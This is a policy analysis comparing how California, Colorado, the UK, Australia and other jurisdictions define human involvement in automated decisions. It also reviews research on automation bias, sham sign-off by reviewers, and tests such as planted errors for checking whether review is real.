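Under a further exception, employers do not have to offer an opt-out if they use the software only to assess applicants for hiring, and the software works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.

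### The dispute over California's scope

In April 2025, the board asked staff to narrow the rules. Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that he was "pleased to learn" of this, while the board's chair, Jennifer Urban, described the ADMT rules as "cut to the bone". Urban was surprised to hear that the rules would cover only 10% of businesses. Another member, Jeffrey Worthe, preferred to start with a low number and add more businesses later. The agency's general counsel reminded the board that it could lawfully adopt stronger protections even if they cost more.

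Board member Alastair Mactaggart feared that the separate rules on risk assessments for profiling would catch ordinary office software, such as door cards and spreadsheets of working hours. The same objection could also be made to a word as broad as "facilitate", but limiting the rules to significant decisions largely resolves it. Opening an office door is not a decision about whether to hire someone, so the agency could have excluded door cards and still covered a bank whose loan officers rely heavily on a score.

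The agency, however, said it wanted to begin with what it considered a higher-risk use of ADMT, bring its definition closer to those of other jurisdictions, and simplify compliance. It may widen the definition later. Starting with unreviewed decisions is sensible if qualified reviewers catch many of the software's mistakes. But if they mostly follow its advice, the excluded decisions may be nearly as risky as the covered ones.

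Business groups objected both before and after the narrowing. In February 2025 CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the agency was exceeding its authority and drastically underestimating costs. In August CalChamber still complained of a rushed process and a "paper-thin" economic analysis, and warned that tens of thousands of people would lose their jobs. The agency itself predicts 92,000 lost jobs in the first year, but also 358,000 new ones in the tenth. Both figures cover the whole package, including the cybersecurity audits, so they are little help in judging the definition of ADMT.

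A commenter warned that deleting the term "artificial intelligence" would let companies claim that their algorithms were AI and therefore exempt. The CPPA rejected this argument because the definition covers any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making. The agency seems clearly right, since the definition does not depend on what a company calls its software.

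### Proving a sham review in California

National Law Review points out that sufficient human involvement lets an organisation avoid the ADMT rules' "burdensome compliance activities". A business that relies on such involvement has good reason to log what its reviewers do, but one whose reviewers merely click through decisions may prefer to keep no logs.

The documents that would help an investigator come mostly from businesses that accept they are covered. Only covered businesses have to send notices describing how the software contributes to decisions or complete a risk assessment for ADMT, so a business that wrongly places itself outside the definition will produce neither. The agency also removed the need for human involvement from the safeguards it suggested businesses consider in those assessments, reasoning that covered uses no longer have such involvement.

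Businesses that conduct risk assessments must report each year how many they completed for each type of activity, and an executive must certify the information under penalty of perjury. The first reports are due by 1 April 2028. If a large lender reported assessments for selling personal data but none for ADMT, the agency would have a reason to ask how the lender decides on loans.

In an enforcement case, the agency would ordinarily have to prove that the reviewers did not analyse the files. A business that relied on the appeal exception would more naturally have to show that it qualified. This difference could decide cases where records are missing. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber because the company had not substantiated its account of human review. A California judge who placed the burden of proof on the agency might rule the other way on the same facts.

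### Colorado: from "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a "consequential decision" about someone or were a "substantial factor" in making one. These included decisions about jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. A substantial factor was one that an AI system generated, that helped to make the decision, and that could alter the outcome. The law firm Paul Hastings contrasts this approach with California's focus on replacing human decision-making. Colorado's act would have covered a tool that ranked job applicants if its ranking could change who got the job, however carefully a person reviewed it.

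Colorado's act excluded AI intended for a "narrow procedural task". It also excluded AI that detected patterns in past decisions, provided it didn't replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review. Both closely resemble grounds in the EU's Article 6(3) filter, which lets providers exempt listed systems from the high-risk rules. Colorado left out the EU's ground for "preparatory" tasks, the most obvious one for a vendor that says its tool only sorts applications. But it also left out the EU's rule that systems that profile people can never be exempt, so a vendor could still have tried to describe a scoring tool as procedural.

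No company had to test these exclusions. Legislators postponed the act's start date from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*, 2026). Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in federal court, and the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce it while a replacement was pending. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, so the 2024 act never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

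Colorado's replacement law applies to consequential decisions made from 1 January 2027, although xAI's lawsuit could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that the attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the law's disclosure requirements by the same date.

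The new act drops the category of "high-risk" AI and instead covers ADMT that an organisation uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision. PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of ADMT, which begins with technology that "processes personal data and uses computation". The act might therefore cover a scoring formula that nobody would call AI.

The required degree of influence also seems to have changed. Under the old act, it was enough that an output assisted the decision and could alter it. The new wording, "materially influence", ordinarily suggests an actual effect on the decision. A loan officer might decide to refuse an application and then see that the software also recommends refusal. She could say that the recommendation had no influence on her, though it might well have changed the decision of a colleague who saw it before deciding.

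Colorado's act covers a system only if it materially influences decisions, so whoever enforces the act would ordinarily have to prove that influence. The EU AI Act uses similar wording to exempt listed systems that do not materially influence decisions, and the provider has to explain in writing why its system qualifies.

Under this test, an employer gains nothing by having a recruiter approve every ranking, because the approvals are evidence of the software's influence. The employer would have to fake independent judgment by the recruiters. It might tell them to write a few words about each applicant's experience, then present these notes as the real reasons for the rejections.

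An honest employer could produce better evidence by having recruiters record a provisional decision before they see the software's score, then log any later change. If they change only three decisions in 1,000, the software probably has little influence. To fake such a log, the employer would have to get recruiters to look at the scores first or backdate their decisions, and every recruiter who did so would be a potential witness.

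Companies also have less reason to avoid the new act. It concentrates on transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026), whereas the old one would have required risk management and steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Covered organisations must therefore provide human review in Colorado, while in California human review can take them outside the ADMT rules. An employer whose recruiters read every application carefully, but give the software's ranking a lot of weight, would be outside California's rules and probably inside Colorado's.

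The new act makes accommodations for insurers, creditors, healthcare organisations, schools and makers of medical devices, according to Holland & Knight (2026), so these organisations may have an easier argument. The act also voids contract clauses that would make one party pay for another's discriminatory use of ADMT. Employers therefore can't rely on a vendor to cover their own discrimination, which gives them more reason to find out how the software works.

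### The United Kingdom: "no meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR's word "solely" after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a recruiter's click can no longer take a process outside the law on a literal reading of "solely". The definition puts into statute much the same idea as WP251, the EU regulators' guidelines on token involvement.

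Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The act does not specify how this affects the assessment, but presumably the more a decision rests on a profile, the more the human must add. If software predicts applicants' job performance and the recruiter sees nothing else, profiling accounts for the whole decision. The factor is less useful where software applies a fixed rule without evaluating anyone, such as rejecting every application that arrives after the deadline, because the recruiter's click to confirm the rejection is no more meaningful when there is no profiling.

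The UK act has no equivalent of California's three conditions. This makes it harder for a business to satisfy the wording while ignoring its purpose, but it also makes it harder for an honest business to know when it has done enough. Ministers can decide by regulation whether human involvement in particular types of case counts as meaningful. They could use this power to rule out a common form of sham review, or to exempt an industry whose reviewers do very little.

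The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also replaced Article 22's general prohibition on significant decisions made solely by machine. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive. An organisation may now automate these decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It therefore has less to gain from pretending that a human was involved. The prohibition survives, with exceptions, for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

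For most employers, this removes the main reason for nominal human sign-off, the risk that a solely automated rejection would be illegal. The remaining duties are similar to those in Quebec, where a human must intervene only when someone asks.

An employer that insists its recruiters decide may be worse off than one that automates openly. Most of the employers in the ICO's recruitment inquiry thought their tools only supported decisions, and many would now have a lawful way to automate them. If they keep calling the process human and leave out the safeguards, they break the law by neglecting duties they could have met fairly easily. Employers still have a strong incentive to pretend that a person decides where the prohibition on automation remains strong. For example, an employer that screens applicants partly on health data gains a great deal if it can persuade the regulator that a person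 made the decision.

Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* notes that the UK government called the new regime a "more permissive framework". The regime has the same drawback as the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, because applicants get a human review only if they know to ask for one.

The act's rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies are in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the amended part of the Data Protection Act. They use the same definition of meaningful involvement but cover only decisions with adverse effects, so they exclude automated decisions in a suspect's favour.

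### The UK regulator's guidance and the burden of proof

On 31 March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026). In *AI and recruitment*, Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, followed by a code of practice that the ICO has a statutory duty to write.

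Under the UK test, a person's involvement is meaningful only if it is active and genuine. The person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. A review that begins after the decision has taken effect, as with Uber's automatic suspensions, would be a safeguard, but the decision would still fall within the definition.

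ICO's draft *What is ADM* distinguishes a profile from the decision that uses it. In one of its examples, an insurer's risk score is profiling, and setting a customer's premium from that score without meaningful human involvement is automated decision-making. In California, the same premium would fall outside the ADMT rules, however little a human was involved, because the agency removed insurance from its list of significant decisions.

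The ICO's draft impact assessment, ICO (2026), refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. This could reflect confusion about the test as easily as bad faith.

A UK organisation that wanted a reviewer to approve automated decisions without really considering them would have to fake her reasoning as well as her presence. Job descriptions and training certificates would show her authority and competence, but the ICO could ask for examples of decisions she changed before applicants heard the result. It could also compare her workload with her hours. For example, a recruiter who supposedly considered 2,000 applications in an eight-hour day would have had about 14 seconds for each.

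The act does not expressly assign the burden of proof, but UK data protection law still requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply with its basic principles. This requirement supports the approach of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, although that judgment does not bind British courts. An organisation that claims human involvement should therefore expect to produce evidence of it. A business in California has less reason to expect this, even though its reviewers must meet more precise conditions.

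### Australia: disclosure with or without a human

From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require organisations to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. According to *APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information*, guidance from the Australian privacy regulator (OAIC), the duty applies if a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related to making" one, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests.

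According to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision-making*, the policy must list the kinds of decisions that programs make alone and, separately, the kinds to which they contribute in this way. An employer that adds a recruiter to approve every ranking can at most move its hiring decisions from the first list to the second. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision-making transparency under the Privacy Act* explains that the duty applies to decisions made after it begins, even if the organisation collected the information or started using the program earlier. Australia therefore does not have the exemption for old systems that weakens the Canadian directive and the EU AI Act.

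To stay off both lists, an organisation would have to dispute whether "substantially" or "directly" applied to its software. It could say that a score was one minor input and so not "substantially" related to the decision, or that software that only chose which files a recruiter opened first was not "directly" related to it. OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) asked for views on such terms and on borderline cases, including personalised prices and a job advert that a company shows only to some people. It is debatable whether anyone has made a decision about the people who never see the advert.

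The law covers simple software as well as AI. Thomsons' *Opening the black box* describes a range from spreadsheet formulae to fully automated AI models. Governance Institute of Australia (2026) asked the regulator to narrow "computer program" to programs that "think, act or learn autonomously", by which it meant automated decisions without human oversight. Under that definition, an employer could avoid the law by pointing to a recruiter who oversees the ranking, which the current wording prevents.

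The case for such a narrow reading is weak when the duty amounts to a few paragraphs in a privacy policy. Organisations have little reason to avoid a duty that is so easy to meet, but such a duty also has limited effect. A rejected applicant can read that an employer uses software in hiring and still not know whether it affected her application.

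## Whether human reviewers change automated results

Article 22 of the GDPR, Quebec's section 12.1 and California's ADMT rules stop applying once a person takes a real enough part in the decision. This exemption makes sense only if reviewers catch many of the software's mistakes without adding too many of their own. Psychologists have studied how people supervise machines since at least the 1980s, and they have found that some reviewers defer to software when they shouldn't, while others overrule it for bad reasons.

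### Deferring to software and overruling it unevenly

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. A recruiter might reject an applicant whom the software ranked low, even though the applicant's CV lists a qualification the software missed. She might also overlook a forged certificate because the software raised no alert. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research on live facial recognition in London, where police officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were.

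*Selective override* means departing from a machine's advice more often for some groups than for others. In several parts of the United States, judges see a score that predicts the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. According to studies Green cites, judges often overrode recommendations to release people and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In some places, using the scores therefore widened racial disparities in detention.

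A judge may know something the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness, so it is hard to call any single override wrong. A persistent racial gap in decisions about people with the same score is much harder to defend. Yet these judges had the authority to disagree with the software and used it, so they would look like meaningful reviewers if the only test were whether they ever departed from its advice.

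### Polish job centres and Cigna's doctors

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, the software scored each answer from 0 to 8, and the total determined the profile. People in the third profile could apply for very little help. The clerk could change the profile before approving it, but clerks did so in less than 1% of cases, according to official data cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

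The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, attributes weak oversight to organisational problems as well as psychology. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A clerk whose manager has banned overrides has no real authority to change results, even if regulations grant it. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same software, also finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how well staff could oversee it.

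The 1% figure may understate the clerks' influence. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), some clerks let the computer decide, while others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted it to suit the jobseeker. Clerks could presumably adjust a profile by choosing different answers during the interview, which the official count might miss. They may also have seen little reason to change many profiles, since fewer than 13 in every 100 registered unemployed people received any help from an employment programme in 2011, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) report in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*.

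Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, mainly because it held that parliament should have decided what data the software could use, not because of the clerks. The government scrapped the system in December 2019.

Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from company documents, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. These figures don't show how often the doctors overrode the automated result.

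A class action followed in July 2023. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's system let doctors deny claims in batches, according to Akin Gump's *Cigna Faces Class Action Lawsuit Regarding Automated Claims Decisions* (2023). They cite the 1.2-second average as evidence that nobody assessed the claims individually. If doctors did work in batches, they may not have opened most of the files.

Cigna replied that the software checks billing codes for common, low-cost procedures so that doctors get paid faster, and that it denies nobody care because the check happens after treatment. The timing limits the harm a mistake can do, though a patient may still have to pay the bill. Cigna's reply doesn't explain how a doctor could review a claim in 1.2 seconds. Perhaps a doctor has little to add when software only compares two codes, but that would justify changing the legal requirement rather than meeting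 it with a click.

The Cigna figure is stronger evidence than Poland's low override rate that reviewers sign off on results without checking them, because nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. Poland's rate could instead reflect careful clerks and excellent software, but that seems unlikely, since 44% of job-centre staff said in an official evaluation that the tool was useless in their daily work.

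### Green's case against human oversight policies

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He concluded that the evidence supported none of these approaches, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong and usually make things worse when they overrule it.

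Green also argues that these policies legitimise flawed tools. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. It was worried about errors and bias but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them, which didn't make COMPAS any more accurate. The court upheld the sentence in the case before it because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score which can't change a sentence is useless. If it can change the sentence, the defendant depends on the judge to notice when it is wrong, and judges often don't.

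Human reviewers can also be blamed for a system's mistakes. After a facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the vendors and the police chief faulted the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks responsibility lies mainly with whoever chose to use such a system.

Green makes a very persuasive case against buying a tool that nobody would trust on its own and then hiring someone to watch it. His case is weaker against laws that exempt reviewed decisions. Such an exemption can be justified if reviewers are good enough that the decisions no longer need the law's other safeguards, even if reviewers aren't reliable in every case. How good they must be depends on the safeguards and the kind of review. Green himself cites a few studies in which review helped.

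Green also opposes letting algorithms decide alone. He would require an agency to publish evidence that its proposed oversight works before it could adopt an algorithm, and would give the public a say in whether the agency adopts it.

### Experiments with professionals

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Its paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants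 who had added well or repaid a lot.

The researchers split the professionals into three groups:

| Group | Size | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 460 | Nothing |
| "Fair" model | 474 | Ignored gender and nationality |
| "Generic" model | 477 | Strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans |

The researchers told the third group that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate. These professionals followed it as often as the second group followed the fair model. Neither group followed the software much. Even when the software graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

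The recommendations still changed who got chosen. The professionals favoured women when they worked without software. This gap disappeared when they used the fair model, and they discriminated against women when they used the generic model. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals departed from the software almost as often as they followed it, so they were not simply approving its output. Yet discriminatory software still produced discriminatory choices, which suggests that disagreement alone does not prove real review. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following the software every time.

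EU Policy Lab (2025), in a summary for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well, but whether oversight perpetuates discrimination depends on what it is compared with. Professionals ignored nearly half of the generic model's advice, which probably reduced the effect of its bias against women without removing it, so using the software without human reviewers might have led to more discrimination.

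The experiment was also simpler than real hiring. Participants saw six characteristics of each candidate and no CVs, and they had a few euros at stake instead of their jobs. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Under pressure from a manager, they might have followed the software more.

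Doctors seem more inclined to defer to automated results. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment, published in *Radiology*, in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. According to the published results, the most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

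Doctors also defer to language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with optional advice from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for those who received correct advice. All 44 doctors had taken a course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which probably makes the remaining ones harder for a doctor to notice.

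In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen applicants for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. They based the racial preferences in the recommendations on estimates of bias in real systems. Participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

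It isn't clear why these participants followed biased advice so much more than the professionals in Italy and Germany did, though experience may be part of the reason. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed thought they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than software, and doubted that software could rate an interview. People who are confident in their own judgment may resist bad advice, but they will also resist good advice.

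### When review helps

One of the more encouraging field studies Green cites is from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. When a technical fault made some scores wrong, staff overrode many of them. They could notice these errors because they had other information about the family, whereas a recruiter who sees only a ranking has nothing to compare it with.

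The EDPS cites aviation research suggesting that time pressure worsens automation bias. But time alone does not prevent it. The doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, more than 12 minutes per case, and the planted errors still misled many of them.

Green considers it promising to have reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion, and cites two studies in which prompting reviewers this way helped. EDPS notes that some radiology departments already encourage doctors to work this way. The drawback is that it takes reviewers more time, so an employer that buys ranking software to avoid reading 100,000 applications gains little if its recruiters must read them all first.

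The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers judge an automated result better when they know why the software reached it, though lawmakers often assume they do. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations were especially harmful when they came with simple explanations. Green cites a study in which explanations increased people's trust even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. But the EDPS cites a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggesting that explanations can reduce overreliance if the task is hard, the explanation is simple and the reviewer has something to gain from being right. An explanation probably helps most when checking it takes less effort than deciding the case from scratch.

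Reviewers respond to what their employer rewards. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many passed them on without proper review because management set volume targets.

Some organisations require reviewers to give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval each time they override an automated result. This could restrain reviewers who override results out of prejudice, but it also makes agreeing easier than overriding. An organisation could reduce that effect by also asking reviewers to justify a random sample of their agreements.

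Reviewers who have practised on cases where the software failed show less automation bias, according to the EDPS, though Green cites evidence that training never eliminates it.

EDPS also adopts the condition that the reviewer must have "fitting intentions", which California's three-part test for reviewers lacks. A recruiter who understands the software, studies the whole file and has full authority can still use that authority to favour men. Intentions are hard to test under a statute in a single case, but a regulator can look for patterns across many cases.

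### What an override rate can show

An override rate is easy to calculate and easy to misread. Suppose that software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 200 errors. A perfect reviewer overrules exactly those 200 and has an override rate of 2%. An investigator who saw that she agreed with the software 98% of the time might take her for a rubber stamp. Other reviewers compare with her as follows:

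| Reviewer | Override rate | Errors caught | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 | 200 |
| Catches every error and nothing else | 2% | 200 | 0 |
| Overrules 2% of cases at random | 2% | About 4 | About 392 |
| Catches half the errors but also overrules 5% of correct results | 5.9% | 100 | 590 |

The perfect reviewer and the random one override the software at the same rate. The reviewer who overrides it most often looks the most independent, but leaves almost three times as many wrong decisions as the software would have made alone.

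An override rate is more informative if the investigator also knows how often the software is wrong. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer who approves all 10,000 of its decisions has missed 200 errors. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure would be worrying if the system were wrong 20% of the time, but could be reassuring if it were wrong 5% of the time. Without the error rate, the figure is a reason for a regulator to investigate but doesn't show whether the officers really reviewed the cases.

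Green adds a good reason for the law not to demand frequent overrides. If software needs many of them, its owner should improve it or stop using it.

A regulator can learn more by planting errors among the results that reviewers check. Airport security uses a similar test called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fake weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and then tells screeners whether they caught them. An employer could add invented applications to a recruiter's queue, each with an automated result that the file clearly shows is wrong.

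Twenty planted errors are enough to test whether a recruiter checks automated results. A careful recruiter might catch 15 or more. One who overrules 2% of cases at random would catch fewer than one on average, and has less than a 1% chance of catching three or more. The test should also include invented files with correct results, because otherwise a recruiter who overrules everything would get a perfect score.

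Recruiters may learn to recognise the invented files that contain planted errors, and an employer that designs its own test will be tempted to make the errors obvious. The software's real errors may be subtler, such as undervaluing experience from abroad. A regulator could reduce these problems by choosing the files itself, or by using past cases in which the software later turned out to be wrong.

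A regulator could test whether reviewers override the software more often for some groups by planting pairs of files that have the same low score and differ only in the applicant's gender or nationality. A recruiter who overrides the score for the German applicant in 30 of 100 pairs and for the Italian in 15 is changing the software's results, but her overrides favour Germans.

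## Which drafting choices resist avoidance

An employer could use the applicant-ranking software from the earlier examples, which its vendor openly sells as a hiring tool, in three ways. It could let the software send the rejections, have a recruiter click "confirm" on each one after ten seconds, or have a recruiter read each file with the score in view and then decide. The table shows whether each law would apply in each case, assuming that the employer is otherwise subject to it. Canada's directive doesn't bind private firms, so for that directive the employer is a federal department.

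| Law | Software rejects | Recruiter clicks "confirm" | Recruiter reads each file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Yes | Disputed if she nearly always follows the score; otherwise no |
| UK, 2025 act | Yes | Yes | No, if she genuinely considers the file |
| Quebec, section 12.1 | Yes | Disputed: "exclusively" might exclude any human role | No |
| Canada, federal directive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
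| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes | Yes | Disputed: depends on the weight of the score |
| California, ADMT rules (from January 2027) | Yes | Yes | No, if she understands the score and can overrule it |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Yes | Yes | Disputed, but probably yes: the score must affect the outcome |
| Australia, privacy policy duty (from 10 December 2026) | Yes | Yes | Disputed, but probably yes: the score must relate "substantially and directly" to the decision |

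Every law in the table covers automatic rejection. Only under Quebec's could an employer seriously argue that the law doesn't apply because of the human click. Under the GDPR, the position on the click rests on regulators' guidelines and national judgments, such as the Amsterdam appeal ruling against Uber, not on a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice.

The laws differ most in how they treat an employer whose recruiter reads each file. California, Quebec and the UK base coverage on what the human did, so the employer falls outside their rules. The Canadian directive and the AI Act base coverage on what the software does or is for, so the recruiter's reading doesn't affect it.

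Canada's directive is also easier to enforce than California's rules in this respect. A reviewer who just clicks to reject someone and one who reads the whole file can leave the same record: a name, a date and a rejection. An investigator in California has to find out which happened before she knows whether the rules apply, but one in Canada doesn't because the directive covers both.

### Purpose, assistance and influence

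If a law covers products based on their purpose, as the AI Act does, the click in the earlier cost model no longer saves the employer the cost of the legal duties, so the employer has no reason to pay for it. The vendor may instead change what it sells or how it describes the product.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, software that chooses which social media users see a job advert is high-risk, but software that chooses only which websites carry the advert is not, because anyone who visits the site can see it. A vendor that switches from choosing people to choosing websites may reduce the risk of excluding anyone. But if the software picks websites whose readers are nearly all young men, women looking for work are still unlikely to see the advert. The Commission could answer that this targets a group of people, which its exemption does not allow.

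A list of purposes can also cover outsourced uses. Where the AI Act lists uses by public authorities, it generally includes private firms acting on their behalf, so a police force can't avoid the rules by hiring a contractor to run the software.

The main weakness of a list is that it will always miss something. For example, the preamble to the European Union's 2026 regulation acknowledges that biased tools for assessing applications for public permits or licences can restrict people's rights, even though they fall outside the high-risk category. Legislators responded by letting more organisations use sensitive data to check for bias, but did not add these tools to the list.

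Canada's directive covers systems that only assist a human decision, but it sets lighter duties for systems with less impact. In the cost model, this lowers the cost of compliance for low-impact systems, so organisations have less to gain from avoiding the definition.

Tying duties to an impact score creates a new temptation to understate the impact, because an organisation benefits from ending up just below any large step in the scale. In France, where many labour-law duties began at 50 employees, far more firms had 49 employees than 50. A headcount is easier to check than an impact score, so a Canadian department could probably understate its score more easily than a French firm could understate its headcount.

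Increasing duties in smaller steps would reduce the incentive to change an answer to get a lower score. If moving from one impact level to the next adds 180,000 dollars in costs, a department one point over the threshold can save the full amount by changing one answer. If the same increase were spread over nine steps of 20,000 dollars, changing one answer would save only 20,000. However, smaller steps would make the set of duties more complicated, and some duties, such as having a human decide, are hard to divide.

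Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines software as materially influencing a decision if its output is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and affects the outcome. Its examples of affecting the outcome include ranking, scoring and recommending. This definition makes it harder for an employer to argue that its recruiter would have rejected a candidate without the software's score. It also blocks the easiest way to avoid New York's law, which is to give another factor at least as much weight as the score.

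In the cost model, influence tests make pretence more expensive, but they can also make a penalty less likely because influence is hard to prove.

The bill is easier to avoid through its exclusions. It exempts tools that a person uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. A vendor could replace its score with a short summary of each CV that ends with "limited relevant experience". A second exclusion for summaries applies only if the system produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. A court could read "solely" in the first exclusion to mean much the same, but the vendor could plausibly argue otherwise. Canada's guide, by contrast, includes summaries that officers use to determine eligibility. The UK Home Office could also have relied on the word "route", because it said that its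 visa tool only allocated applications.

Colorado's bill also excludes activities related to fraud prevention, so a vendor might present its ranking tool as a detector of exaggerated CVs. The bill covers only work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship. A platform that ranks self-employed cleaners would fall outside it, although the Commission considers such a ranking high-risk.

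The bill applies both an influence test and a purpose test to general-purpose chatbots. It exempts technology that answers consumers' questions or generates content for them if an acceptable use policy prohibits its use in consequential decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions. The chatbot's developer is probably exempt if it has such a policy, but an employer that uses the chatbot to rank applicants shouldn't be, because the employer intends that use.

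### Criteria, overrides and linked components

**Criteria for real involvement.** A definition can specify what a reviewer must do, as California's three conditions do. Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" adds that the reviewer must consider the relevant "primary evidence" available and must not default to the software's output. The first requirement would make it difficult for an organisation to show the reviewer only a summary by the same software that produced the score. The second directly addresses automation bias, although an authority would probably need a test, such as planted errors, to detect a reviewer who always defers.

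In the cost model, criteria make each sham review more expensive. The employer with 100,000 decisions a year spends about 11,000 euros on ten-second clicks. If a believable imitation of review takes two minutes, because the recruiter has to open the CV and type a reason, the cost rises to about 133,000 euros. With duties of 300,000 euros and a penalty of 5 million, nominal sign-off then pays only if the chance of a penalty is below

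(300,000 − 133,000) ÷ 5,000,000 ≈ 3.3%

compared with 5.8% before. The improvement is real but modest, and the honest employer has to meet the same criteria.

How a law uses its criteria for human review matters as much as their wording. In California, an employer falls outside the rules if its reviewer meets the criteria, so it gains by claiming that every review qualifies. In Colorado, the employer is already covered and owes a rejected applicant such a review on request, "to the extent commercially reasonable". It can't escape its other duties through a sham review, but it can save money by arguing that a proper one would cost too much.

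The AI Act overrides its own exemptions when a listed system profiles people, so the vendor of the ranking software can't gain an exemption by calling it "preparatory". Changing the description might take almost no effort, but to avoid the rules the vendor has to remove the prediction, which is probably what its customers are paying for.

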